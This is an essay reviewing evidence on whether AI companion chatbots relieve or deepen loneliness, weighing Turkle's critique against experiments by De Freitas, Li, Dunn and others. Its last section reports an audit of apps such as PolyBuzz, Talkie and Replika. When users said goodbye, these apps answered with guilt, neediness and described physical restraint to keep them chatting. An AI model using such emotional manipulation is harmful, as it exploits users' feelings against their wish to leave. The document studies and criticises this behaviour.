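# Do AI companions relieve or deepen loneliness? Sherry Turkle, Julian De Freitas and the evidence

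## Loneliness, AI companions and Sherry Turkle's warning

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick lists Replika, Kindroid, Nomi and Character.AI among the leading brands, though many people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, in the same way. Researchers disagree about how such company affects lonely people. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, has argued since 2011 that it leads people to expect less of one another. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has found in experiments that chatting with a companion temporarily relieves loneliness.

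Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on the question asked. According to the publisher's description of Turkle's latest book, *Artificial Intimacy*, on its MIT STS page, over 70% of teenagers and nearly a third of US adults were relying on AI for companionship and emotional support in 2025. "Relying" is probably too strong. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried a companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a third of adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

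Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. People can be content living alone, or lonely despite having a spouse and a busy office. Momentary loneliness, which is how lonely a person feels right now, can drop without changing how lonely that person usually is over weeks or months.

The standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its short form asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9. Researchers report differences between groups as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of the scores). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. At that size, a random member of the less lonely group would be less lonely than a random member of the other group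 about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the companion at random, so the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, that is evidence that the companion caused the difference. In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly but don't assign them anything. If heavy users in a panel grow lonelier, the app may be responsible, or people who were already becoming lonelier may have started using it more.

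### Furbies, robot seals and the people who held them

Turkle's evidence comes from interviews and observation rather than from either kind of study. In *What happens when AI becomes your friend?*, she described her background to Kane, DelViscio and colleagues as that of a psychologist and an ethnographer, someone who studies people in their own surroundings. *Alone Together* (2011) drew on fifteen years of work and interviews with more than 450 people, according to The Aquila Report's review of the book, also titled *Alone Together*. Half of the book concerns phones and social networks, and the other half concerns robots: the Furby, a furry talking toy; AIBO, Sony's robot dog; My Real Baby, a doll with changing facial expressions; and Paro, a robot seal pup intended for old people in care. Turkle and her assistants gave these robots to children and nursing home residents, then watched and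 asked questions.

One exercise in the book, which Turkle credits to the computer scientist Freedom Baird, is to hold a Barbie, a gerbil and a Furby upside down. People will hold the doll that way until their arms get tired, but the gerbil hardly at all. The Furby whimpers that it is scared, and most people soon turn it upright, a little embarrassed because they know it is a toy. In a nursing home, Turkle watched a 72-year-old woman she calls Miriam stroke a Paro robot seal and tell it that she could see it was sad. Miriam's son had broken off contact with her, and Turkle thinks she was comforting herself through the seal.

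Fieldwork like this can show that a reaction exists and reveal things nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. Turkle told NPR, in an interview excerpted by MIT News, that her method "was just to listen to people", and she found attachment to machines long before most psychologists were looking for it. But she did not draw a random sample, so we cannot know from the interviews how common Miriam's response is. She also had no comparison group, so we cannot know how Miriam would have fared with a cat, or with nothing. A friendly researcher who brings a robot seal to a nursing home is company too, so some of the good cheer may have been a response to the visitor.

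### From "better than nothing" to "better"

Turkle's argument from this material starts with the claim that people come to love what they nurture. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, written during the covid quarantine, Turkle recalls that children and their parents grew attached to a digital pet in a plastic egg that only needed to be fed on schedule. They grew attached because they took its requests for care as a sign that it cared for them, though it had no capacity for empathy.

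Turkle reports that people begin by calling a robot pet better than nothing, because a grandmother is allergic to dogs, for example, but soon call it simply better, because the robot dog will never die. Chatbots have the same appeal. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle attributed it to companionship without judgment, drama or social anxiety.

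Turkle objects to this ease. People who confide in a machine don't risk the boredom, disapproval or quarrels they might face with a friend, and they don't have to put up with a friend's needs in return. Turkle holds that intimacy without vulnerability is not intimacy, and that it does nothing to prepare people for the real kind. She argues that people who get used to machine company come to find human company slow and demanding, and settle for less of it. *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026) opens with a line from Turkle, "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver."

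Turkle thinks expectations changed even before the machines existed. In Psychotherapy Networker's *The Empathy Gap*, she recalls someone who saw no problem with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, working as a psychiatrist, reasoning that if it could behave like one, it could be one. By the early 2000s she had met this reasoning so often that she gave the name "robotic moment" to the point at which people were ready to accept machine therapists and companions that nobody had yet built.

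The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The fieldwork strongly supports the claim that people become attached to machines by nurturing them. It gives decent support to the shift from "better than nothing" to "better", at least as a change in how people talk. "Intimacy without vulnerability is not intimacy" is closer to a definition, so no experiment could overturn it. Interviews are weakest as evidence that machine company fails to prepare people for one another and that their expectations fall as a result, because these are claims about cause and effect over years. In its description, the publisher goes further and says chatbots are "producing a generation more alienated, depressed, and lonely than ever before", which Turkle's method could not establish.

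Turkle does not deny, though, that the comfort is real. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, the preface to a new edition of her 2015 book, she describes giving a talk at a college reunion in June 2024. She held up her phone and told ChatGPT that the reunion was emotionally hard for her, and a resonant male voice urged her to take care of herself. She was taken aback, even though she had spent days steeling herself against it. She spent the rest of the talk explaining why chatbots cannot hear anyone. Her classmates, many of whom had lost partners or were ill, then asked her to help them put the program on their phones.

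Turkle thinks AI companions draw people in by comforting them. She told CNN, in remarks that MIT News quotes, that AI may give "the sense of a quick fix, but is not sustaining". This comes close to predicting that AI companions reduce momentary loneliness but not lasting loneliness. She would therefore expect the short-term relief that De Freitas found, and it does not refute her warning.

### Pretend empathy and the word "I"

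Turkle uses the term "pretend empathy" for caring language from a machine that has no experience of what it describes. Her early example came from Replika, where she made a companion named Kate during the quarantine. When she asked whether it got lonely, it replied that it sometimes did. When she asked what loneliness felt like, it said "warm and fuzzy".

The example is dated, because current chatbots describe loneliness fluently. Turkle's complaint in 2020 that such a program "can only disorient and disappoint" is also hard to reconcile with her reaction at the reunion four years later, that the thing was too good. But her core objection, that the machine has no stake in the conversation and no life in which the user plays a part, applies however good its replies are.

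Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*, published on 29 September 2026, extends this warning to every stage of life, from childhood to death. Cooperman (2026), in an essay on the book also titled *Artificial Intimacy*, highlights an eight-year-old in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and regards them as the same kind of thing. Cooperman also quotes the rule that Turkle thinks chatbots follow, which is to neutralise negative feeling, soothe anxiety and affirm the user.

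The book's most practical complaint is that chatbots call themselves "I". "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," Turkle told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, because there is no "I" there and people are biologically wired to respond as if there were. She used the phrase again in the title of an Atlantic essay, "The Original Sin of AI". According to its subtitle, the harms are clear enough to act on now. Turkle rejects the usual objection that people will treat things as persons whatever the things say, as when they name their cars. She answers that naming a car is a projection onto something inert, whereas a chatbot behaves in ways that *demand* the response.

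That is a fair distinction, but Turkle's own fieldwork suggests that the pronoun "I" is not the main problem. Miriam confided in Paro, which does not speak at all. A chatbot that never said "I" might be a little less seductive, but it would still remember the user's troubles and ask about them the next day.

Turkle has also tried talking to a chatbot playing her dead mother, Harriet, as So (2026) recounts in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*, a review of the book for the New Republic. Harriet died of cancer in 1968, when Turkle was in college. She had hidden the illness, the two had begun to grow apart, and she died before they could reconcile. More than half a century later, a research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play Harriet. The chatbot could bring up the summers at Rockaway, the photograph that won a Brooklyn baby contest, and the Christmas lights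 that mother and daughter went to see although the family was Jewish. When Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, it described a quiet, warm morning by the sea.

The words sounded wrong to her, sentimental and clichéd. She knew nobody was there, but she could not take her eyes off the screen and went on to ask the most personal questions, including why Harriet had left her father.

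This one session illustrates most of the argument. The false Harriet's specific details all came from a book Turkle had written, so it could answer the question about the marriage only by repeating her account or inventing something. The line in *Artificial Intimacy* that chatbots provide "mirrors rather than relationships" is close to literally true here. The living Harriet kept secrets, and could have refused the question or been hurt by it. Turkle's expertise didn't protect her either, which fits an older story that Gleick retells. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words back into questions. His secretary knew exactly how it worked, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

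The session is good evidence of the pull, but not of harm. It doesn't show that Turkle expected less of living people afterwards, and a grieving person might well benefit from finally typing the question.

### Did empathy fall?

If machines and screens make people less able to relate to one another, the decline should be measurable. In *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), which is mostly about phones, Turkle cited a study that seemed to show it. Sara Konrath, then at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues had pooled 72 samples of American college students who completed the same empathy questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores fell on two of its scales, concern for others and the habit of taking another person's point of view, and most of the fall came after 2000. News reports put the drop at 40%, and Turkle used that figure.

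Konrath and a different set of colleagues extended the series in *Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018* (2023) and found that the decline had reversed, with scores on both scales rising since about 2008. Large national surveys of young people showed a similar rise. Over the same years, smartphones went from a novelty to nearly universal among American students. If phones were reducing empathy in any simple way, the scores should have kept falling.

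This does not show that phones are good for empathy. The questionnaire records how empathic people say they are, and much besides phones changed in that decade. The data also end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how AI companions affect empathy. But the same doubts applied to the original decline, which was never strong evidence that technology was the cause. It was the best-known figure in the case for an empathy crisis, and that case can no longer rely on it. The remaining evidence is testimony, such as that of the teachers in *Artificial Intimacy* who describe pupils unable to put themselves in another child's place. The teachers may well be right, but they have no way to compare these pupils with how the same children would have turned out without the technology.

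### The case for a machine that listens

The most direct defence of what Turkle calls pretend empathy is "In praise of empathic AI" (2024), by the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They set aside whether the machine experiences anything and ask how its words make the recipient feel. Human empathy, they point out, is scarce and biased. It takes effort, so people ration it. They empathise more readily with those who resemble them, and doctors and counsellors who must empathise all day burn out. A chatbot does not tire and need not favour anyone. They concede that empathic AI has serious pitfalls, including one Turkle would recognise, which is that people accustomed to tireless attention may lose patience with ordinary human attention.

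The two sides agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether feeling better shows that AI companions are good for people. In the quarantine essay, Turkle argues that someone who feels better after pretend empathy has entered "a situation that diminishes us", and no loneliness score could disprove that. Her explanation for the shortage of human care is political. She told Laine Perfas that there are too few people to provide care because governments have defunded therapy and social work, and that the technology industry makes a problem worse and then sells the solution. She may be right, and this is a reasonable argument for changing policy, but it offers little to someone who has nobody to call tonight.

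Although Bloom signed the defence, he raised a separate worry in the New Yorker in 2025. He argues that the pain of loneliness, like hunger, serves a purpose, because it pushes people to mend a friendship or to notice what they are doing that puts others off. A companion that relieves the pain also removes that motivation, and because it tends to agree with the user, it will not correct them as a bored or irritated friend would. Bloom makes an exception for people, many of them old or ill, whose loneliness has no realistic remedy, since their pain cannot lead them to one.

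This argument is better than Turkle's in one respect, because it does not depend on the machine's empathy being fake or on a particular definition of intimacy, and it becomes stronger as companions improve. It also implies that people who get relief from a companion should spend less time seeking out other people. Researchers can test for this displacement, but they need studies that run for months.

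The website for Turkle's 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy* carries only admiring press extracts, but one of them raises a different difficulty. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Andrew McDiarmid notes Turkle's admission that sometimes all the real has going for it is that it is real. Readers who do not already value the real for its own sake will want to know what else it offers.

The harsher criticism of Turkle dates from her earlier books, and much of it still applies. In *Fear of Screens*, Jurgenson objects that writers in Turkle's genre start from a received idea of authentic humanity and diagnose technology as a threat to it, when they could describe who is affected and how. First Things' review, *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), describes Turkle's interviewees as nostalgic and the smartphone as only the latest distraction after the telephone, television and video games. The New Atlantis'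 *Friendship Does Not Compute* asks whether the world of computers lost its innocence or Turkle did. She was once an optimist, and told The Hedgehog Review (2012) that as late as 1995 she was excited by the idea that people could use what they learned in virtual worlds to improve their real lives.

A version of that hope is now the most common thing Turkle hears from users, who say they talk to chatbots as practice for talking to a boss or a lover. In a Wired interview excerpted in MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*, she calls practice a myth and says that in "the warm soup of total acceptance" the chatbot becomes the endgame. She may be right about the people she has met, but her interviews could easily miss users who practised on a chatbot and then talked to their boss, because they would have less reason to sit down with a researcher who studies attachment to machines.

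## Does a conversation with a companion make people less lonely?

Julian De Freitas became interested in loneliness in 2022, while writing a business-school case study about Replika. The app's investors told him that one of its main attractions was that it made users less lonely. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he then built a friendly chatbot, talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and was struck that it made him feel better. He set out to measure this feeling, which Turkle had heard people describe.

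De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first checked whether users of real apps talk about loneliness. They obtained two days of conversations from Cleverbot, a chatbot launched in 2008, and found that users explicitly expressed loneliness in about 5% of them. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. In the App Store, 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave higher ratings than those who did not (4.7 stars versus 4.0). This shows that lonely people use the apps and that some of them like the result. The team still needed experiments to test whether the apps reduce loneliness, because people who stayed just as lonely may have deleted the app without writing a review.

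### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

In April 2023 the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each person one 15-minute activity. Some chatted with Jessie, a companion running on OpenAI's GPT-3 with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Others texted with another participant, watched whatever they liked on YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them that Jessie was a person. Everyone answered the three UCLA questions before and after the activity, but about how they felt at that moment and on a 100-point scale.

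| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that users took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after a conversation with the chatbot and by 7.1 after one with a human stranger. This result is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that companions relieve loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person".

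"Another person" was a stranger who typed with participants on a website for 15 minutes, and the experiment did not compare Jessie with a friend or a phone call. The groups were also small. The paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 7 points on the difference between the two drops in loneliness, which is about as large as the drops themselves. The result is therefore consistent with the stranger being twice as effective as the chatbot, or much less effective.

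The comparison with YouTube is also inconclusive. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant after using the chatbot and narrowly missed significance after watching YouTube, but the two drops differ by only 3.7 points, with a margin of error of almost 5. Only the comparison with doing nothing shows a clear difference, of nearly 12 points, and some of that difference arose because sitting alone without a phone or a pet made people lonelier.

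The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Excluding half the sample after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the groups did start at rather different levels of loneliness. However, about three-quarters of those excluded had got one confusing question wrong, about what the survey had asked them, and that mistake has no obvious connection with loneliness. The researchers repeated the analysis without excluding anyone for that question and report that every result held.

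The researchers analysed only the 37% of the deception group who believed that Jessie was human. Their loneliness fell the most, by 9.9 points, though people who found Jessie convincing had probably had better conversations. People who knew they were talking to a machine also got a good deal of relief, more than they had expected. What Turkle calls pretend empathy seems to work even on people who know that it is pretend.

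### A week of daily chats

A year later the team ran a longer study, in which 314 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie now ran on GPT-4, kept a summary of what each user had revealed, and checked in if the user went quiet for two minutes. A control group of 362 people had no chatbot and answered the loneliness questions once a day.

Every session lowered loneliness. Averaged over the week, the loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a small effect (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size each day after that.

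The chatbot users also became less lonely from one day to the next, by about 0.9 points a day. But loneliness in the control group, which only answered questions, fell by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Another possibility is that people tend to report more distress the first time they fill in a questionnaire than they do later. On either explanation, Jessie did not cause the decline over the week, and the study demonstrates only the relief from each session.

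That relief seems to have worn off by the next day. If it had lasted, people who chatted daily should have arrived at their sessions less lonely than people who never chatted. The users' average score on arrival was 36.6 over the whole week, while the control group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The comparison is rough because the days do not match exactly, but it shows no sign of a lasting benefit. Straight after a chat, the users were less lonely than the control group, significantly so on four of the seven days.

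*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the Journal of Consumer Research, is worded more carefully than the earlier working paper. The working paper's abstract described the companion as reducing loneliness "over the course of a week", which became "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" in the published version.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a chatbot session took 20 minutes and the control survey took less than two. If Jessie bored or irritated the people who left, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it was. The researchers matched chatbot users with demographically similar controls and got the same results, but age and sex are poor predictors of who enjoys talking to a chatbot. Their other check, which included the dropouts, is more convincing and also produced similar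 results.

People who answer questions about loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly bot may also guess what the researchers hope to see. In a final experiment with 713 people, the team therefore asked about loneliness only at the end. People who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for people who had talked to a bot that could do little besides arithmetic and grammar, an effect size of 0.40. Since nobody had answered an opening questionnaire, it cannot have caused this difference.

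### Feeling heard

The team tested the limited bot in an experiment to find out why Jessie helped. They gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. Jessie was caring and friendly. A neutral assistant would discuss most subjects, but in formal, concise language without emotional responses. The limited bot helped with grammar, sums and unit conversion, and declined everything else. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited bot.

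De Freitas and colleagues think the explanation is feeling heard, the sense that a listener has paid attention, understood and shown respect. On statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", participants gave Jessie an average of 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. Their ratings of conversational skill, such as keeping track of context, were closer together, at 82, 69 and 51. The team estimated that feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as skill did.

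The experiment is firm evidence that a caring manner brings more relief than a neutral one, because the researchers assigned the manner at random. They could not assign the feeling of being heard. People rated it in the same sitting as their loneliness, so anyone Jessie had cheered up for some other reason might have rated Jessie generously on everything. The bots also differed in other ways, since Jessie had a name and the other two labelled each message as AI-generated. Feeling heard probably explains much of the difference in relief, but this design cannot separate it from general warmth.

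The published article addresses two rival explanations, that people feel better because they have opened up or because the chat distracted them. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) summarises the results, which De Freitas presented at a business-school seminar in Bangkok. The chatbot relieved loneliness more than writing a journal, which lets people open up without a listener, and more than watching YouTube, which distracts them. Research from Durham University is consistent with this. Among 1,447 people in Britain and the United States, those who saw their companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive tended to be less lonely, according to ResponseSource's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*. This is an association, though, and less lonely people may simply judge their companions more favourably.

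The psychologist Nicholas Epley reads the evidence differently. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection, "because, in the end, there's nothing there". The rating of 71 out of 100 counts against his view if feeling heard is the same as being known, but the two may well be different. For example, a train passenger can feel thoroughly heard by a stranger on a long journey and be just as lonely the following week.

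### Sam, the stranger and the one-sentence diary

In a trial published in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relief builds up over repeated conversations. They recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a bot called Sam, and some wrote a single sentence about their day. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes Sam as a custom chatbot that listened, validated feelings and checked in. The students completed the UCLA scale before they started and again on day 15.

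Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among those who talked to Sam, which was no better than the one-sentence diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li said the result surprised the team, who had thought Sam might do as well as a random student.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy in the chat logs than the human partners did. The students also exchanged eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, so neither a lack of warmth nor a lack of use explains why Sam failed. They were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, which is the kind of short-term comfort that De Freitas had found. But after two weeks, the students who talked to Sam were about as lonely as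 those who kept a diary.

Li thinks that Sam's users missed the chance to give something back. Students showed far more empathy to their human partners than to Sam, and looking after someone else may help people feel that they matter. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a party. By the end, a third of the students with human partners had swapped contact details. If people need to give care, designers could build companions that ask for it, though De Freitas has found apps exploiting that impulse when users try to leave. But a chatbot can't provide invitations, however well it converses, if those are what people need.

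De Freitas replied to the study in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). He points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both objections are fair. The meeting may have given the human pairs an advantage, so the trial probably overstates the benefit of texting a complete stranger. But the meeting cannot explain why Sam did no better than a diary. A faulty memory might, because a companion that forgets every earlier conversation is a poor friend.

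### Replika against Wordle

The companion still showed no overall benefit when it was compared with word games instead of a human partner. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 American adults either to use Replika or to play the New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked screenshots to make sure they did. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

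Guingrich and Graziano's null result can rule out a large change in either direction, but not a small benefit or a small harm. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, the size of the drop in one of De Freitas's daily sessions.

They did find one difference between the groups. After one week and again after two, Replika users were more likely than the game players to say that they wanted support, company or someone to talk to right then. The difference had disappeared by day 21. If a companion dulls the pain that sends people out to find friends, as Bloom worries, Replika users should have been less likely to want these things. But their answers could also mean that ten minutes with Replika had left them more aware of what they lacked, so this is weak evidence for either side.

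Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the game players said they had kept playing at some point, while only 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting. Most people given a companion by a researcher evidently do not get hooked, but we can infer little from this about people who seek one out. In the same trial, participants who began with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Loneliness at the start predicted neither seeing Replika as humanlike nor reporting larger effects.

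### Relief that does not add up

These studies measured loneliness in different ways. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a chat, and found relief. Li's team and Guingrich and Graziano asked about loneliness in general, after weeks of chats, and found no benefit beyond that of a diary or a crossword. Both findings can be true, as Turkle would expect. De Freitas now describes his own results in much the same way, writing in a 2026 paper that the benefits do not accumulate from one session to the next, "indicating acute rather than durable relief".

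The choice of comparison also matters. De Freitas cites a six-week trial he co-authored, in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. But the comparison group got no app, so a diary or a daily word game might have worked just as well. Evidence on general chatbots weakly suggests the opposite effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants became a little less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks than when they gave it up for a day.

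Every model the researchers name is now obsolete. Jessie ran on GPT-3 and then GPT-4, and Sam on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model even when it was new. A companion built on one of today's much stronger models would probably make people feel better after each chat than Jessie did. Its effect on lasting loneliness is harder to predict. Sam already showed more empathy than the students' human partners, so more eloquence might add little. A reliable memory over months could matter more, but none of these trials tested one.

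They also did not test the people who might need a companion most. Li's students were only mildly lonely on average and were surrounded by potential friends on campus. Dunn, the study's senior author, says that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. De Freitas reports that lonelier participants gained more from his chatbot, but that may partly be because people who score unusually high on any measure tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between.

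One study of severely lonely students in China did find lasting gains. PsyPost reports that students who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious. The comparison group had more support than a diary provides: counselling, health education events and teachers whom the researchers had encouraged to give them more attention. If other researchers can repeat the result with random assignment and a comparison group that texts with a person, it would be the best evidence so far that companions help very lonely people over several months.

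## How companion apps keep users from leaving

Companies that sell companions usually gain when people use the app more, because their income depends on it, whereas the researchers who built Jessie and Sam gained nothing if participants stayed longer. De Freitas and two co-authors, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, therefore studied what popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They released their paper in 2025, and it appears to still be a preprint, which is how De Freitas cited it in 2026. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a webinar abstract with the same title as the paper, describes the moment when a user leaves as "commercially exploitable".

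Users can leave a chatbot without saying goodbye, but in real conversations they said it about 11% to 20% of the time, depending on the data set. They did so more often after long conversations, and on some apps more than half of those ended with a goodbye, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave and gives the app a last chance to prevent it.

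### Twelve hundred goodbyes

In the audit, simulated users exchanged four messages with an app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times with each of six apps, starting afresh each time so that the app could not draw on earlier chats. Two people then read the apps' replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. A reply counted as manipulative if it was emotionally loaded and tended to keep the user in the chat.

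| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative farewells |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after the bot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
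| Ignoring the goodbye | The bot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to goodbyes 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The widely quoted 43% comes from the abstract of the paper's first version. The average counts every app equally, however many people use it, so neither number is the chance that a typical user will get such a reply.

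The sixth app, Flourish, sent no manipulative farewells in 200 replies, which the team takes as evidence that companies can build companions without them. But De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and holds shares in it, according to the disclosures in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the six-week student trial of the app that he co-authored. Biased coding can't easily explain a count of zero, and the two coders agreed on every Flourish reply. The bigger problem is that Flourish is a wellness coach that sends people off to write a journal or compliment someone, so its result is weak evidence on whether a company could run a romantic companion this way and stay in business.

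The audit also cannot show whether any company intended these replies, and De Freitas and his co-authors leave the question open. A company might have told its bot to resist goodbyes, or trained it on whatever kept people chatting. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may grab the user's arm simply because possessive boyfriends in fiction do.

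### What "14 times" means

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 paid participants chat with Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then displayed a notice that the required time was up and a request to send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics (the team left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

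After the neutral farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The claim that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the difference of 3.37 messages, which is more than 14 times 0.23. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages, 82 seconds and 15 words. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone keeps typing after a polite goodbye. The second message also promises more information, so people have to reply ("Sure what is it?") to find out what it is.

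The other four tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages and kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. All four clearly beat the neutral farewell, but many people who kept typing were still trying to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative farewell, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Over 40% were polite. After Jessie "grabbed" one participant, they offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

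The most common tactic in the audit, telling users they were leaving too soon, was one of the weaker ones in the experiment. The curiosity hook was by far the strongest, but made up only 16% of the manipulative farewells. If companies had tuned their bots to keep users from leaving, we might expect it to be more common. This is weak evidence that much of the behaviour comes from the characters and the underlying models.

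It is unclear how well these results apply to lonely people who have used a companion for years. Participants had only just met Jessie, and they said goodbye because the software prompted them to. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, and De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, "No one should feel like they're immune to this." But we can't infer much about the effect of a year of nightly conversations from ten extra minutes. Someone with that history might find "I need you" much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

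The team did not measure loneliness after the farewells either. An extra 80 seconds with a companion probably makes little difference to loneliness on any one evening. The harm would come if people regularly lost sleep or time with friends this way, but the experiments were too short to detect that.

### Curiosity, anger and the intention to quit

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt on reading Jessie's reply. The team then checked which feelings each tactic raised and whether people who felt them more strongly chatted more. Curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent a quick retort and left. One person answered the arm-grabbing line with "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment explained none of the extra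 engagement, so a company could not easily defend these replies by arguing that people stay for fun.

The result for curiosity is weaker than it looks, because one of the statements that participants rated, "I wanted to learn what the chatbot would say next", is very close to saying that they wanted to continue. The researchers also could randomly assign only the replies, not the feelings, so random assignment does not establish that the feelings made people continue. The loneliness experiments have the same limitation for feeling heard.

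In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 43 after the curiosity hook, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose to 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the arm-grabbing. How manipulative people thought the reply was best predicted their inclination to stop. The hook is polite and something a friend might say, whereas the other two lines are needy or threatening. The comparison also favored the hook, because the neutral reply was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now".

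De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation by curiosity. He slightly overstates this, since participants rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply. According to Harvard VPAL, people who perceive manipulative intent are also less likely to keep chatting because they are curious.

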